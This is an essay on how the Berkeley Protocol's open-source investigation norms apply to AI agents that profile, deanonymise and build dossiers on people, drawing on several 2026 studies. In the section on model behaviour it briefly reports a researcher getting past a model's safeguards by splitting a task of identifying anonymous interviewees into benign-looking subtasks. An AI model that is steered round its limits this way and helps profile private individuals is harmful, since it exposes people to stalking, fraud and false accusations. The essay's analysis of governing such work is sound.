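# What open-source investigators' norms offer for governing AI-automated investigation

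## What is open-source investigation, and why does it have rules?

Open-source investigation is the systematic use of publicly available information to establish facts. Investigators work from social media posts, photographs, videos, official registers, government statistics and satellite images. The common abbreviation is OSINT, for "open-source intelligence". Many journalists and civil society groups now prefer OSINV, for "open-source investigations", because the older term has military connotations, as Di Salvo (2026) notes in *Turning OSINV inside the machine*. Neither term refers to open-source software, which is code that anyone may read and modify.

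The practice predates the internet: in the early and middle twentieth century, analysts searched foreign radio broadcasts and newspapers for intelligence. The web, social media and smartphones then multiplied the material, and some investigators came to depend on it. UN investigators often start work on a massacre long after it happened, and the state concerned may refuse them entry, so a bystander's video can be the closest they get to the scene.

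Until recently the work also took a skilled person hours or days. AI agents, which are language models that plan and carry out many steps with tools such as web search, can now do much of it. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) found that these agents matched professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost. Investigators wrote their rules for people, at a time when the labour required kept most private lives from being investigated.

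### What counts as open source

The standard definition comes from the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020, final edition 2022), a manual by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. Open-source information is information that "any member of the public can observe ..." without special legal status or unauthorised access. Observing mostly means opening a web page. Purchasing covers commercial databases that sell to any paying customer, and requesting covers freedom-of-information applications, which a state agency must treat alike whoever sends them. A database that serves only police or licensed private investigators is not open-source.

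Content is harder to classify when a platform shows it only to registered users, as many do. The Berkeley Protocol counts such content as open source if anyone may register, access is legal in the jurisdiction, and the investigator breaches no privacy or security control. Investigators may log in under an invented identity for their own safety, provided they keep a record of it.

Leaked or hacked data, such as a stolen customer database, is technically open source once someone has posted it where anyone can find it, because the investigator did not break in to get it. Law and ethics may still restrict what the investigator does with it. The label "open source" only describes how people can get information, so it doesn't settle whether they should use it.

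The firmest boundary in open-source investigation is contact with other people. Reading a stranger's posts is open-source work, but the Berkeley Protocol treats anything learned by messaging that stranger about the posts as closed-source information. An AI agent with access to an email or messaging account could cross this boundary by sending one message.

### From a video to a finding

Suppose a twenty-second video appears on a social network. It shows a man in a grey jacket knocking a cyclist to the ground on a city street and kicking him. The caption names the city and claims the attack happened yesterday. Nobody names the attacker. The Berkeley Protocol divides an investigation into six phases, which an investigator would apply to this video roughly as follows.

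She begins with *online inquiry*. She writes down her question (what happened in this street, and when?) and searches for other copies of the clip, other camera angles and local reports. She uses several search engines, because results vary with the device, the location and the user's history, and she may monitor a hashtag for a few days in case more footage turns up. She also keeps several explanations in mind. The clip could show an unprovoked attack, the second half of a fight that the cyclist started, or a scene that friends staged.

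Before saving anything, she makes a *preliminary assessment*. She asks whether the item is relevant, whether it looks reliable at first sight, whether it is safe to download, and what duties she would take on by holding it. She also asks how soon it might disappear, which is urgent here because platforms are especially likely to remove violent footage. Commenters under the video have started posting photographs of local men who look a bit like the attacker. She doesn't save these, because they don't help answer her question about the event.

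*Collection* means capturing the item in a form that others can check later. The investigator records the web address, the page's source code and a dated image of the full page, and downloads the video file. She then computes a hash value, a string of characters derived from the file's contents. If anyone alters the file afterwards, recomputing the hash will give a different string.

*Preservation* keeps the material usable after the platform or the uploader deletes it. The investigator stores the original untouched, works on a copy, and logs everyone who handles either one. Lawyers call this log the chain of custody.

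*Verification* covers the source, the file and the content. She looks for the earliest copy she can find and checks whether the uploader's other posts fit a person living in that city. That copy may not be the original, which could have passed through private message groups first. The file's metadata might give a time and a device, though platforms often strip them out. She matches the scene to a map using a pharmacy sign, a tram line and the shape of a roof, which is called geolocation. She works out the time of day from the length of the shadows, which is called chronolocation. The road is wet, and weather records show rain on Tuesday and none yesterday, so the caption has the date wrong.

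In *investigative analysis* she pieces the evidence together and looks for gaps. For example, a second clip, filmed from across the road, might begin ten seconds earlier and show what came before the first blow. When she finds a gap, she goes back to searching, and the phases often repeat several times.

### What happened, and who did it

By now the investigator may be able to say that a man in a grey jacket attacked a cyclist outside a particular pharmacy at about six o'clock on Tuesday evening. She has verified the event, but she doesn't know who the man is. Identifying him is a separate task that is much less likely to succeed.

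Her claims about the event rest on fixed things outside the video that anyone can look up, such as a building, a weather record and the angle of the sun, so a sceptical reader can repeat the whole comparison. A face gives the reader no such reference to check. The Berkeley Protocol asks for special caution when investigators analyse human features to identify a specific person, because the work usually needs forensic training and untrained judgements can be inaccurate or prejudicial.

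Searching more people produces more false matches. Suppose the city has 500,000 men, and a face comparison wrongly matches one stranger in 10,000. Checking all of them would flag about fifty innocent men and at most one guilty one. If the attacker was visiting from another town, everyone flagged is innocent. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that the difficulty of linking anonymous accounts to real people also depends on the number of candidates and the chance that the right person is among them. When that chance is very low, nearly any name an investigator offers is likely to be wrong.

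The two errors also harm different people. If the investigator picks the wrong street corner, she is embarrassed and publishes a correction, but if she picks the wrong man, someone who was at home on Tuesday evening may lose his job or find a crowd at his door.

Identification usually yields more than a name. Clearview, a facial-recognition company, has been testing a tool that starts with a face match and finds possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social media accounts, as Lacsina reported in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* in September 2026. The output is a dossier, a report on one person assembled from many sources. If the initial match is wrong, the tool could produce a detailed and convincing file on a bystander.

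Identifying people can still be legitimate. A war crimes prosecutor eventually has to name a perpetrator, and even ordinary verification involves learning something about whoever uploaded a video. But a rule that suits one of these tasks can be far too loose or too strict for the other.

### Who investigates

OHCHR and the Berkeley centre wrote their manual mainly for people who investigate international crimes: tribunal investigators, national war crimes units, UN commissions of inquiry and human rights organisations. What they collect can later support cases brought by others. A UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar used open-source information alongside first-hand accounts, and the Gambia later relied on the mission's reports when it brought a genocide case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice.

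Journalists use the same methods to document war crimes and environmental damage. Police forces have used them for decades; Statewatch, a civil liberties group, quotes a spokesman for New Scotland Yard's open-source unit describing its work to a conference in 1999. Companies use them too. Hu (2016), in *Responsible Data Concerns with Open Source Intelligence*, gives the example of Goldman Sachs, which uses public information to spot market and political risks. The Stanley Center's *OSINT Ethics Workbook 2022* (2022) addresses freelancers as well as large organisations. Volunteers also take part from home, some of them very skilled.

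Other people also use open-source techniques, but no manual addresses them. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a stranger's motives for profiling somebody online, which range from phishing and harassment to screening candidates as a headhunter and enriching a shopping platform's customer records. Lermen and colleagues add stalking. To identify the street in a photograph, a stalker can use the same technique as a tribunal investigator.

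Professional investigators and stalkers face different constraints. A tribunal investigator expects opposing lawyers to question her methods in court. A newspaper has editors and can be sued for libel. A stalker answers to nobody until a victim finds out and the police get involved. Even for professionals, Millett (2023) describes a patchwork of ethical standards and a relative absence of legal restraints, which leaves the people and communities under investigation exposed to harm. Most of the rules in this field are therefore professional norms, which bind those who choose to accept them.

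### Why public availability does not settle the matter

An obvious objection to having any such rules is that gathering items into a file seems to take nothing from anybody if every item is already public.

American courts argued over this in the 1980s. The FBI held "rap sheets", summaries of arrests, charges and convictions, on more than 24 million people. A CBS correspondent and a press-freedom group requested the sheet on Charles Medico, whose family company a state crime commission had linked to organised crime. They asked only for matters of public record, and an appeals court found that he had little privacy interest in them. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). Justice Stevens wrote that there was a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by diligently searching courthouses and police stations across the country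 and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". Releasing the summary would destroy what the Court, adopting the government's phrase, called *practical obscurity*, the privacy people have because public facts about them are scattered and hard to assemble.

The ruling was narrow. The Court was interpreting an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, not deciding whether anyone has a constitutional right to such privacy. It restrained an agency that already held the compiled file. Private people remained free to gather the same records from the courthouses, though the expense stopped them. The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2014 by restricting a private company. As Paleka and colleagues recount, it ordered Google to delist a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt, reasoning that the aggregation a search engine makes possible can interfere with privacy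 even when every source is public.

Practical obscurity protects facts that are already written down somewhere, but combining harmless pieces of information can also reveal facts that nobody had written down. This is called the *mosaic effect*. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a student posts a screenshot of an acceptance email from a computer-security conference, with the name masked, and calls it a first paper. Another of the student's posts praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the poster's city, which has only one university. The conference publishes its accepted papers with authors and affiliations. An AI agent works out the student's name from these details.

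In a real case from the study by Paleka and colleagues, an agent worked out one volunteer's home address from an email domain that encoded the street and house number. The volunteer commented, "I don't think this is recorded anywhere on the internet". It makes little sense to ask whether the address was public, because it became findable only when the agent inferred it.

Attending a demonstration is a public act, but Statewatch warns that a police note of someone's attendance can count against them years later.

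Investigators cannot simply stop combining public facts, because that is also how they expose wrongdoing. The reasoning that identifies the student could also identify the commander of a unit that shelled a hospital. But the two ideas do show that compiling public facts has its own consequences and needs its own justification. The Berkeley Protocol therefore tells investigators to weigh a person's reasonable expectation of privacy even in public material, and to collect only what a stated purpose requires.

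### Where a rule could bind a machine

A human investigator learns such norms from her training and from her sense of what colleagues would think of her. An AI agent works for whoever uses it, and that person may never have heard of the norms. A developer or a regulator could enforce a norm on the system itself in two places.

One is *model behaviour*, meaning what a model does or refuses to do because of its training and instructions. Given the assault video, a model might geolocate the street but decline to name the man. Such a limit applies to every user at once. But the model has little besides the conversation to go on, and a prosecutor and a stalker can type the same words. Users can also disguise what they are doing. Lermen and colleagues describe an earlier researcher who got past a model's safeguards by splitting the identification of anonymous interviewees into tasks that each looked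 benign.

The other is *access control*, a limit on who may use a capability, for what purpose and how often. The FBI's rap sheets are an early example. Congress allowed their release to banks, licensing officials, the securities industry and the nuclear industry for set purposes, and the FBI could cancel an agency's access if it passed the records on. An AI company could similarly restrict face identification to vetted organisations that log each search. The prosecutor could then use it and the stalker couldn't, provided that somebody checks who is asking and keeps control of the system. Nobody can do either with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

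## How much of an investigator's work can AI agents do?

Whether anyone needs such limits depends on how much of the work the agents can do. Researchers have mostly tested them on finding out about a person's life from their name and on working out who is behind an anonymous account. Journalists have begun using agents to read more public material than a newsroom has time for.

### Finding out about a named person

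The most direct evidence is a contest that Paleka and colleagues ran between an AI agent and three professional private investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour. Antipov (2026) describes the contest in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, an article on a Russian security news site. The investigators and the agent answered the same 88 questions about seven volunteers' family ties, romantic relationships, places of residence and other personal details. The investigators could use their ordinary tools, including paid databases and AI services. The agent could use social networks, public registers, websites, photographs and commercial databases, including services that search data from past leaks, but it had no access to closed government or company systems.

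The investigators took about four hours and $284 per case, and answered 55% of the questions correctly. The agent reached the same score for $16, an eighteenfold saving. When the researchers let it spend an average of $70, about a quarter of an investigator's cost, it answered 78% correctly, including 15 questions that none of the three investigators had answered correctly. The extra $54 added 23 percentage points, a much smaller gain per dollar than the first $16 produced.

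Seven people is a small sample. If the 88 questions were independent, a 55% score would have a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way. The true margin is wider because the questions aren't independent: someone whose relatives post constantly is easier to research on every question. The contest therefore can't establish that the agent and the investigators perform exactly equally at $16, but the eighteen-to-one price gap is large enough that this uncertainty matters little.

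The conditions also favoured the agent, because the investigators could not interview witnesses, visit places or consult certain records that aren't online. How much this matters depends on the work. Interviewing is a large part of a private detective's job but falls outside open-source investigation, while requesting a paper court file falls within it. The contest therefore tests online research reasonably well, but it is a poor test of detective work.

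It also skipped identifying an unknown person, the step where investigations most often go badly wrong. The agent needed a name and enough other information to tell the volunteer apart from people with the same name, and an investigator looking for the man in the grey jacket has neither.

### What the subjects found in their own files

In the second part of the study, the agent wrote full dossiers on about 140 volunteers, at about $100 per dossier. The dossiers averaged 12,800 words and 12 photographs. Eighty-nine volunteers read theirs in full and completed a questionnaire. They rated the dossiers' accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. Their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce the same dossier, which would cost about $2,200 at the investigators' hourly rate.

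The accuracy rating deserves more weight than the estimate of hours, because people know whether a file describes their own family correctly, but few have ever commissioned an investigation. The averages also leave out the fifty or so volunteers who didn't complete the questionnaire. They might have given up because the dossier was dull or upsetting, so it's hard to guess whether their answers would have raised or lowered the averages.

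The volunteers reported a median of 11 findings that surprised them. One dossier exposed an affair the volunteer had thought well hidden, by reconstructing the dates of two romantic relationships and showing that they overlapped. Another revealed a family tie to a senior military officer, and a third mentioned a relative in a psychiatric institution. *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, adds the case of a volunteer whose father had disappeared years earlier, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know. The dossiers therefore included information about relatives and former partners who had not volunteered. In the questionnaire, 27% of the volunteers said the contents could seriously harm them or people close to them.

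The researchers also tried to fool the agent by planting harmless false details about one volunteer, including thanks to an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, a changed birth year and home town, and slightly altered internship dates. In the finished dossier, the agent noted that the subject appeared to be engaged in light, deliberate obfuscation. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, which was to use up an extra 5% of the agent's budget. The test covered just one volunteer and a handful of decoys, but to catch them the agent had to compare sources, which is a large part of what investigators mean by verification.

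But the agent's checking often failed. Almost 97% of the volunteers found at least one error in their dossier. A closer analysis of 20 volunteers' dossiers classified about 3% of the statements as false and could not determine whether another 2% were true.

Those figures are more consistent than they seem. If 3% of statements are false and the errors fall at random, a file with about 115 statements has a 97% chance of containing at least one false one. A 12,800-word text probably contains many more statements than that.

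In one dossier, the agent mistook a family cat's Facebook page for the profile of the volunteer's sister. In another, it wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating professional achievements, and the volunteer said that such an accusation could destroy a career. 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false statements assessed could have done serious harm. At these rates, a dossier of 300 statements would contain about nine false ones, and about one of those could seriously hurt somebody. A reader who doesn't know the subject has little chance of spotting it among the other statements, which are mostly true.

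The contest scores don't show how human investigators would compare on this point, because a share of correct answers doesn't separate wrong answers from blanks. An investigator who leaves a question blank does much less damage than one who makes up an answer, such as a sister who doesn't exist.

The questionnaire also asked what AI assistants should do with requests to profile someone. Only 42% of participants thought an assistant should usually refuse, while 14% thought it should usually help and 44% took neither position. Their answers are a poor guide to public opinion. They had agreed to let researchers profile them, which suggests an unusual tolerance for it, but they had also just read a long and sometimes alarming document about themselves. Paleka and colleagues want AI companies to treat intrusive investigation of ordinary people as a priority among misuses, and to measure a model's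 ability to do it before release, as companies do with cyberattacks.

### Putting a name to an anonymous account

Lermen and colleagues tested the other job on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. All had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, handles and other direct identifiers, and asked an agent to find the person on the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly. It declined to name anyone for the remaining quarter.

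The agent correctly identified 67% of the people who could be identified (its *recall*), and 90% of the names it offered were right (its *precision*). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these were easy targets. People who link a forum account to their LinkedIn page aren't hiding, so they have had little reason to keep revealing details out of their posts. Every one of them also had a public profile, which an investigator can't assume in a real search. On two smaller groups of Reddit users, recall fell to between 25% and 52%, with precision between 72% and 90%.

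The researchers ran a more realistic test on interviews that Anthropic had published, in which scientists told an AI interviewer how they used AI in their research. Anthropic had redacted parts of the transcripts to protect the scientists. The agent tried to identify 33 of them. It named 11 and abstained or refused in the other 22 cases. The researchers had no list of true names, so they judged the matches by hand. They accepted nine and rejected two because details in the transcripts contradicted those matches.

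Careful redaction can still stop language models from identifying people. Lermen and colleagues cite work by Nyffenegger and colleagues, who found that the models often re-identified people from Wikipedia text but struggled with anonymised court decisions. Lermen and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the agent's contribution from that of its search engine, or rule out that a model had already seen some of the forum posts in training. But more reasoning effort improved the results in their related experiments, which memory alone would not explain.

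It is also unclear how much credit an agent deserves for identifying people in mobility data, which records where unnamed individuals travelled. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026) describes an agent that succeeded in 72% of the cases where the data allowed an unambiguous answer, taking an average of 17 minutes and $2.24 per attempt. In 2007, a researcher named Krumm succeeded with roughly 5% of subjects, but the mapping software and address directories of the time limited his results. The 2026 study also did not test a version without an agent for comparison. It is therefore good evidence that an agent can identify people cheaply, but little evidence of how much of the improvement since 2007 comes from the agent.

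An investigator can also learn a lot about an anonymous person without learning their name. Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, built AutoProfiler, which infers personal details such as occupation, health conditions and relationships from a user's posts. They had found that giving a model all the posts and asking for a profile worked badly, because people reveal such details indirectly and contradict themselves. AutoProfiler is instead modeled on police offender profiling and splits the work among four agents, one to plan, one to collect posts, one to draw inferences and one to sort out contradictions.

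Du and colleagues report that AutoProfiler worked more than 120 times as fast as human profilers, at a fiftieth of the cost. To check for fabricated details, they ran it on 250 Reddit users, who averaged 857 posts and comments each, and sampled 1,000 of the details it inferred. Two of the researchers checked each detail independently and counted it as correct only if both agreed. The system gives every inference a confidence score from 1 to 5, and all the sampled inferences that scored above 3 were counted as correct.

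That test is weaker than it sounds because the Reddit users were pseudonymous, so the researchers could judge whether the posts supported an inference but could not check whether it was true. If a user falsely claimed to be a surgeon, the inference that they were one would count as correct. Du and colleagues therefore also used Twitter accounts of verified figures and people with public profiles, whose details they could look up. Lermen and colleagues report that AutoProfiler extracted such details with between 85% and 92% accuracy. The volunteers in the dossier study were the best placed to check the results, since they could compare each statement with their own lives, and almost all of them found a mistake.

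AutoProfiler doesn't name anyone, because Du and colleagues left that step out, partly on ethical grounds. Naming the person sometimes takes little more work, as Chen and colleagues showed with the student who posted a masked acceptance email.

### Reading for a newsroom

The same techniques can serve an investigation that most people would welcome. A team at BBC Eye, which makes investigative documentaries, built a system of cooperating agents called Haystack to help it investigate Russia's growing nationalist vigilante movement. Once connected to the internet or a database, such agents can fetch and analyse relevant social media posts in bulk. In an account published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), the journalists say they might not otherwise have had time to do this work.

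Haystack is technically similar to AutoProfiler, since both use several language models to collect people's posts and draw conclusions from them. But the journalists wanted to understand a movement, and misreading one post in a thousand hardly changes the overall picture. When an agent is compiling a dossier on one person, a single mistake, such as taking a cat for a sister, puts false information in that person's file.

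The BBC team also supervised its agents, and it included BBC Eye's own open-source investigators, who could recognise a doubtful result. A newsroom's account of its own tool is not a controlled test, so we can't use it to work out how often Haystack was wrong. It does show that experienced investigators chose to hand over the bulk reading while continuing to oversee the work. But this arrangement depended on the team. A user could presumably ask a system that can survey a movement's posts to collect everything that one member has written instead.

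### The parts that these tests leave out

All the experiments above score an agent on whether it gives a correct fact, a correct name or a plausible detail. An investigator who expects to defend her findings must also collect and preserve her material in a form that others can check. An agent that answers 78% of the questions correctly could therefore still produce nothing that a court would accept.

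There is less research on this side of the work. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviews 74 studies and finds that none offers a tested method, with its legal and ethical basis worked out, for obtaining, preserving and presenting dark web material so that courts would admit it. The dark web is the part of the internet people reach through anonymising software. The review calls the lack of such a method the most significant practical gap between the research and what police and security agencies need. Ordinary web pages are easier to handle, but a prosecutor who relied on an agent's findings from them would also have to show where each finding came from.

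An investigator's job also includes deciding whether a person deserves scrutiny and when to stop investigating. In each of these experiments, the researchers picked the targets and set the task, and a score for correct answers doesn't measure how well an agent would make those decisions.

### Lower cost and less skill

Lermen and colleagues argue that their models relied on the same signals a skilled investigator would recognise, and that AI mainly changes the cost of an investigation. AutoProfiler's design supports their argument, since Du and colleagues copied its division of labour from an established police method.

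Some evidence suggests that agents can do things human investigators can't. The agent in the contest answered 15 questions that none of the professionals could, and 12% of the volunteers doubted that any specialist could have compiled their dossier. But if three people can't answer a question in four hours, one of them might still answer it in forty. Most of the volunteers don't do this work, so their doubts, like their estimates of hours, are limited evidence. Both findings can be explained without assuming that agents reason in ways human investigators can't.

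However, the models can do something new compared with older software. In a further experiment, Lermen and colleagues matched Hacker News accounts against a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles and required 99% precision. An adaptation of an earlier matching technique found 0.1% of the matches, and their system found 45.1%. The system found only 4.4% without the stage in which a model reasons about the most promising candidates. That stage involves weighing a shortlist against scattered evidence, which used to need a person.

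Investigations also used to need a trained investigator. Du and colleagues assume that someone using a system like theirs has no expertise in profiling and no knowledge of the subjects the target writes about. Lermen and colleagues used models that anyone can buy access to. Both they and the dossier study withheld their agents from publication, which will slow imitators, but probably not for long.

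The results can be good enough to act on. Lermen and colleagues cite an experiment by Heiding and colleagues, in which agents gathered public information about people and used it to write them personalized deceptive emails. Recipients clicked on the links about as often as they did in emails written by human experts. Profiles don't need to be fully accurate for this purpose, because a fraudster loses little when a detail is wrong.

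The fall in price matters most when someone wants to investigate many people at once. Suppose a government wants to look into 10,000 people who signed a petition. At the prices in the contest, private investigators would charge $2.84 million and work for about 40,000 hours, or some twenty years for one person working full time. The agent would reach the same score for $160,000, and many copies could work in parallel. Practical obscurity used to protect most such signatories, because none of them alone was worth four hours of a professional's time.

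Checking the results by hand has not become cheaper. A person who spent five minutes on each of 300 statements in a dossier would need 25 hours. At $72 an hour, that would cost $1,800, eighteen times as much as the dossier. A second agent could do some of the checking, though it might repeat the first one's mistakes. Anyone who orders 10,000 dossiers because they are cheap has a strong reason not to check them.

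## What does the Berkeley Protocol ask, and which of its rules assume a human?

The Berkeley Protocol, the manual that supplied the definitions and six phases above, is the fullest statement of how investigators should check, record and limit their work. It grew out of a 2009 meeting where the Human Rights Center at Berkeley brought together lawyers, technologists, journalists and activists to discuss how online material could expose human rights violations. Courts and UN missions had no common standard for capturing such material or proving it authentic, and each improvised. The centre later partnered with OHCHR, and they held more than 150 consultations. People from the International Criminal Court, Amnesty International and the investigative collective Bellingcat took part in the workshops.

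OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley modelled the Berkeley Protocol on two earlier UN manuals, the Minnesota Protocol on investigating suspicious deaths and the Istanbul Protocol on documenting torture. They launched an advance version on 1 December 2020, which Renshaw and Chaplin (2020) discussed for the law firm Leigh Day that month. They published the final edition in 2022, for release in the six official UN languages. According to King's College London, the protocol has since supported investigations in places including Ukraine, Myanmar and Palestine.

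The Protocol is a non-binding manual, meant for investigators to adapt to their own mandates and resources. Judges give it force indirectly. International tribunals admit evidence more readily than some national courts do, but their judges still consider how investigators collected an item when deciding how much weight to give it. A war crimes investigator who ignores the Protocol may therefore see her evidence discounted, while someone who never intends to go to court doesn't have that reason to follow it.

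### The fourteen principles

The Protocol sorts its principles into three groups.

| Group | Principle | What investigators should do |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | Accountability | Document their steps so that others can question them |
| | Competency | Have the training and technical skill the task needs |
| | Objectivity | Pursue several hypotheses and correct for bias |
| | Legality | Follow the applicable law, including privacy law |
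| | Security awareness | Know how their own behaviour online creates risks |
| Methodological | Accuracy | Rely on credible material and avoid overstating conclusions |
| | Data minimisation | Collect only what a stated purpose justifies |
| | Preservation | Save relevant material before it disappears |
| | Security by design | Use equipment and storage that are secure by default |
| Ethical | Dignity | Protect the rights and safety of everyone affected, including the accused |
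| | Humility | Recognise their limits and correct their errors |
| | Inclusivity | Include a range of perspectives |
| | Independence | Guard against improper influence and conflicts of interest |
| | Transparency | Avoid misrepresenting themselves |

These principles often conflict. Koenig (2024), in *Ethical Considerations for Open-Source Investigations into International Crimes*, gives the example of an organisation that publishes the exact spot where someone stood while filming a crucial video. This lets readers check the finding, but it also helps anyone who wants to punish the person who filmed it. Koenig, who helped coordinate the Protocol, advises investigators to look first to the law and then to their profession's code of ethics. If neither settles the matter, they should weigh safety, accuracy and dignity.

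Some of the Protocol's fourteen duties carry over to AI agents fairly easily. An organisation can run an agent on an isolated machine with encrypted storage, just as it would for an employee. But the Protocol has one set of rules for investigators, who owe duties, and another for tools, which investigators must understand and test. An agent that decides what to search for, which pages to open and what to conclude is doing an investigator's work, but it can't owe anyone a duty. If it counts as a tool, all fourteen duties fall on the person using it, whether that is a tribunal's investigator or someone looking up a neighbour with a chatbot.

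### Records and testimony

Investigators should document their work from the first search to the final report, by hand or with software, and note which tools they used. They should be able to explain which steps they took, which they left out, and why. Anyone who handles the material should expect that a court may call them to testify. Without these records, a defence lawyer can't properly challenge the evidence and a judge can't tell how far to trust it.

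In some ways an agent can keep better records than a person. The Berkeley Protocol does not require investigators to record every search result, because that would take a lot of work and prove little. They need only note the search terms, engines and paths that led them to something relevant. An agent can log everything, including the results it didn't open. If the defence suspects that the prosecution passed over a page that would have helped its case, a complete log would show whether the agent loaded that page.

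Recording an agent's reasons is harder. A human investigator who ignored a second video can tell the court that she thought it came from another street, and a lawyer can test her answer with further questions. An agent can write down a reason beside each step, but the language model generates that reason the same way it generates any other text, so the reason may not describe what led to the choice.

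The Protocol also requires users to understand their automated processes, and either users or developers to be able to explain them in court. An engineer can explain what a program that captures web pages does with any given page. A language model's developers can describe how they trained it and how often it makes mistakes in tests, but they usually can't explain why it passed over a particular page.

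It is unclear whether a general explanation would satisfy a court. Peake notes in *Challenges of Using Digital Evidence for War Crimes Prosecutions* that international courts have not fully resolved how chain of custody and admissibility apply even to ordinary digital evidence. Software updates could add to the problem, because if a company has replaced a model by the time of the trial, perhaps years later, the original may no longer be available to examine. The Protocol's checklist for new tools includes how often the developer updates them.

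The head of an investigation often testifies in court for the whole team, so she must know what its members did and why. She can question a colleague beforehand and judge whether the answers make sense. Witnesses who aren't experts can generally testify only to facts they personally observed. Suppose an AI agent captures a post, the uploader deletes it an hour later, and nobody on the team saw it online. The prosecution then has to rely on the captured file and on an expert who can vouch for the software.

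Torres Sepulveda, an investigations specialist at the Berkeley centre, and Yolum, a professor of trustworthy AI, raise a different objection in *Symposium on Open Source Investigation Labs* (2025). They point out that an investigator can rerun a conventional machine-learning program on the same input and get the same output. BuzzFeed News experimented with such a program to find unidentified prisons in satellite images of China, and the New York Times trained one to find bomb craters in Gaza. Generative AI, the kind that writes text and drives agents, is less predictable. They conclude that this unpredictability rules out generative AI wherever replicability and traceability matter, including in open-source investigations.

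That conclusion seems too broad. Human searches aren't repeatable either, since two investigators given the same video would search differently. A sceptical reader needs to repeat only the comparison behind the finding, such as checking the wet road against the weather record, and she can do that however an agent found the record. The objection is much stronger against a claim such as "no other footage of the attack exists", because only the search supports it and a second run might find more footage.

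### Testing more than one theory

Investigators should develop several hypotheses without favouring any of them, and they can ask colleagues to review the result. This protects suspects from an investigator who collects only what fits her first theory. Koenig describes journalists who try to report against their own story by looking for facts that would disprove it. Prosecutors commonly have a duty to look for evidence that would clear a person as well as evidence against them, and the Berkeley Protocol recommends that even investigators with no legal powers take on this duty.

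Agents could make this rule easier to follow. Someone who has spent two weeks building a case against one man may not want to spend another week looking for signs of his innocence. An agent can do that for a few dollars. A user could assign a separate agent to each possible explanation of the assault video and have each one search in several languages, as the Protocol recommends.

But the user chooses the question. An instruction like "Find evidence that this man attacked the cyclist" already contains a theory, and an agent that follows the instruction faithfully will probably return one-sided evidence. The Protocol assumes that the investigator has learned to notice this bias, or that someone on her team will. A user working alone has no team to notice it, and a second agent checking the work may repeat the first one's mistakes.

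More searching also can't find facts that nobody posted. Women who share a phone with male relatives may avoid writing about sexual violence on it. Searches about rape mostly return reports about women of reproductive age attacked outside marriage, and can miss men, boys, older women and victims of marital rape. Survivors and perpetrators may use coded language that outsiders don't recognise.

The Protocol's remedy is to find out, before searching, who in the region uses which platforms, and to consult experts who know the coded terms. An agent could draft much of that assessment from published statistics, but it would still be working from material that someone had put online, and a survivors' group may explain its private vocabulary only to a person it trusts. Language is another problem. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* found no evaluation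 in any language other than English among the studies it reviewed, so it offers an investigator working on Myanmar little evidence of how well an agent searches in Burmese.

### Collecting only what the purpose requires

AI agents put the most strain on the Protocol's rule of data minimisation. Under this rule, investigators should collect and process information only if they can state a purpose that justifies it, they need it for that purpose, and the amount is proportionate to what it can achieve. The Protocol adapts this test from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It favours collecting items one at a time and by hand, but accepts that automated bulk collection is sometimes appropriate.

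Limiting collection is meant to protect the privacy of people who merely appear in the material. It is also meant to improve security, since investigators who don't know what they hold can't guard it properly. Over-collection also creates work later. Prosecutors in many criminal courts must give the defence anything that might help the accused, including material they never use at trial, so somebody has to read it all. If an agent saves 5,000 pages, one person reading at two minutes a page would need about 167 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work.

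The preference for manual collection made sense in 2020. A person chose what to save, while a scraper, a program that copies web pages in large numbers, couldn't tell a relevant post from a photograph of the poster's children. An AI agent can often make that distinction by reading each page, and can save only the pages relevant to the question. A developer could reasonably argue that this selective automated collection serves the purpose of the preference.

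However, an agent has to read a page before it can judge the page's relevance, and the test covers processing as well as collecting. A person who glances at an irrelevant profile may remember a little of it for a day, but if she sends an agent instead, the text usually goes to a company's servers and may stay in a log. A log detailed enough to make the agent accountable may contain much of the material that minimisation was supposed to keep out.

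The test also works only if someone states a narrow purpose. "Establish who struck the first blow" rules out nearly everything about the cyclist's family, but every fact about him serves the purpose "Find out everything about him." The agent that wrote the volunteers' dossiers had a task close to that second purpose. The test also doesn't reject a precise but harmful purpose, such as finding a former partner's new address, so investigators need a public-interest test as well.

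Finally, someone who applies the test page by page can miss the mosaic effect. A woman's employer, her running route and her gym's opening hours might each seem relevant to some question about her, but together they show when she is likely to be alone. The Protocol mainly discusses this effect as a way to re-identify people in anonymised data. An agent could approve each page separately and still assemble a file that no investigator could justify.

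### Saving what may disappear

The principle of preservation guards against the opposite mistake, collecting too little before users or platforms delete the material. Peake lists removal by platforms among the obstacles to using digital evidence in war crimes cases. Under the Protocol, if an item seems likely to disappear, investigators should save the most reliable copy they know of and finish verifying it afterwards. The Protocol also allows for the possibility that investigators may collect too much early in a case, when nobody knows what will be relevant.

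Minimisation and preservation therefore conflict, and the Protocol relies on the investigator's judgement to balance them. Her limited time used to help, because if she could save only forty clips on the night of an attack, she had to decide which were worth saving. An agent could save 40,000 posts that mention the street where it happened. Since almost any post might disappear, an instruction to preserve whatever is at risk could justify keeping all of them.

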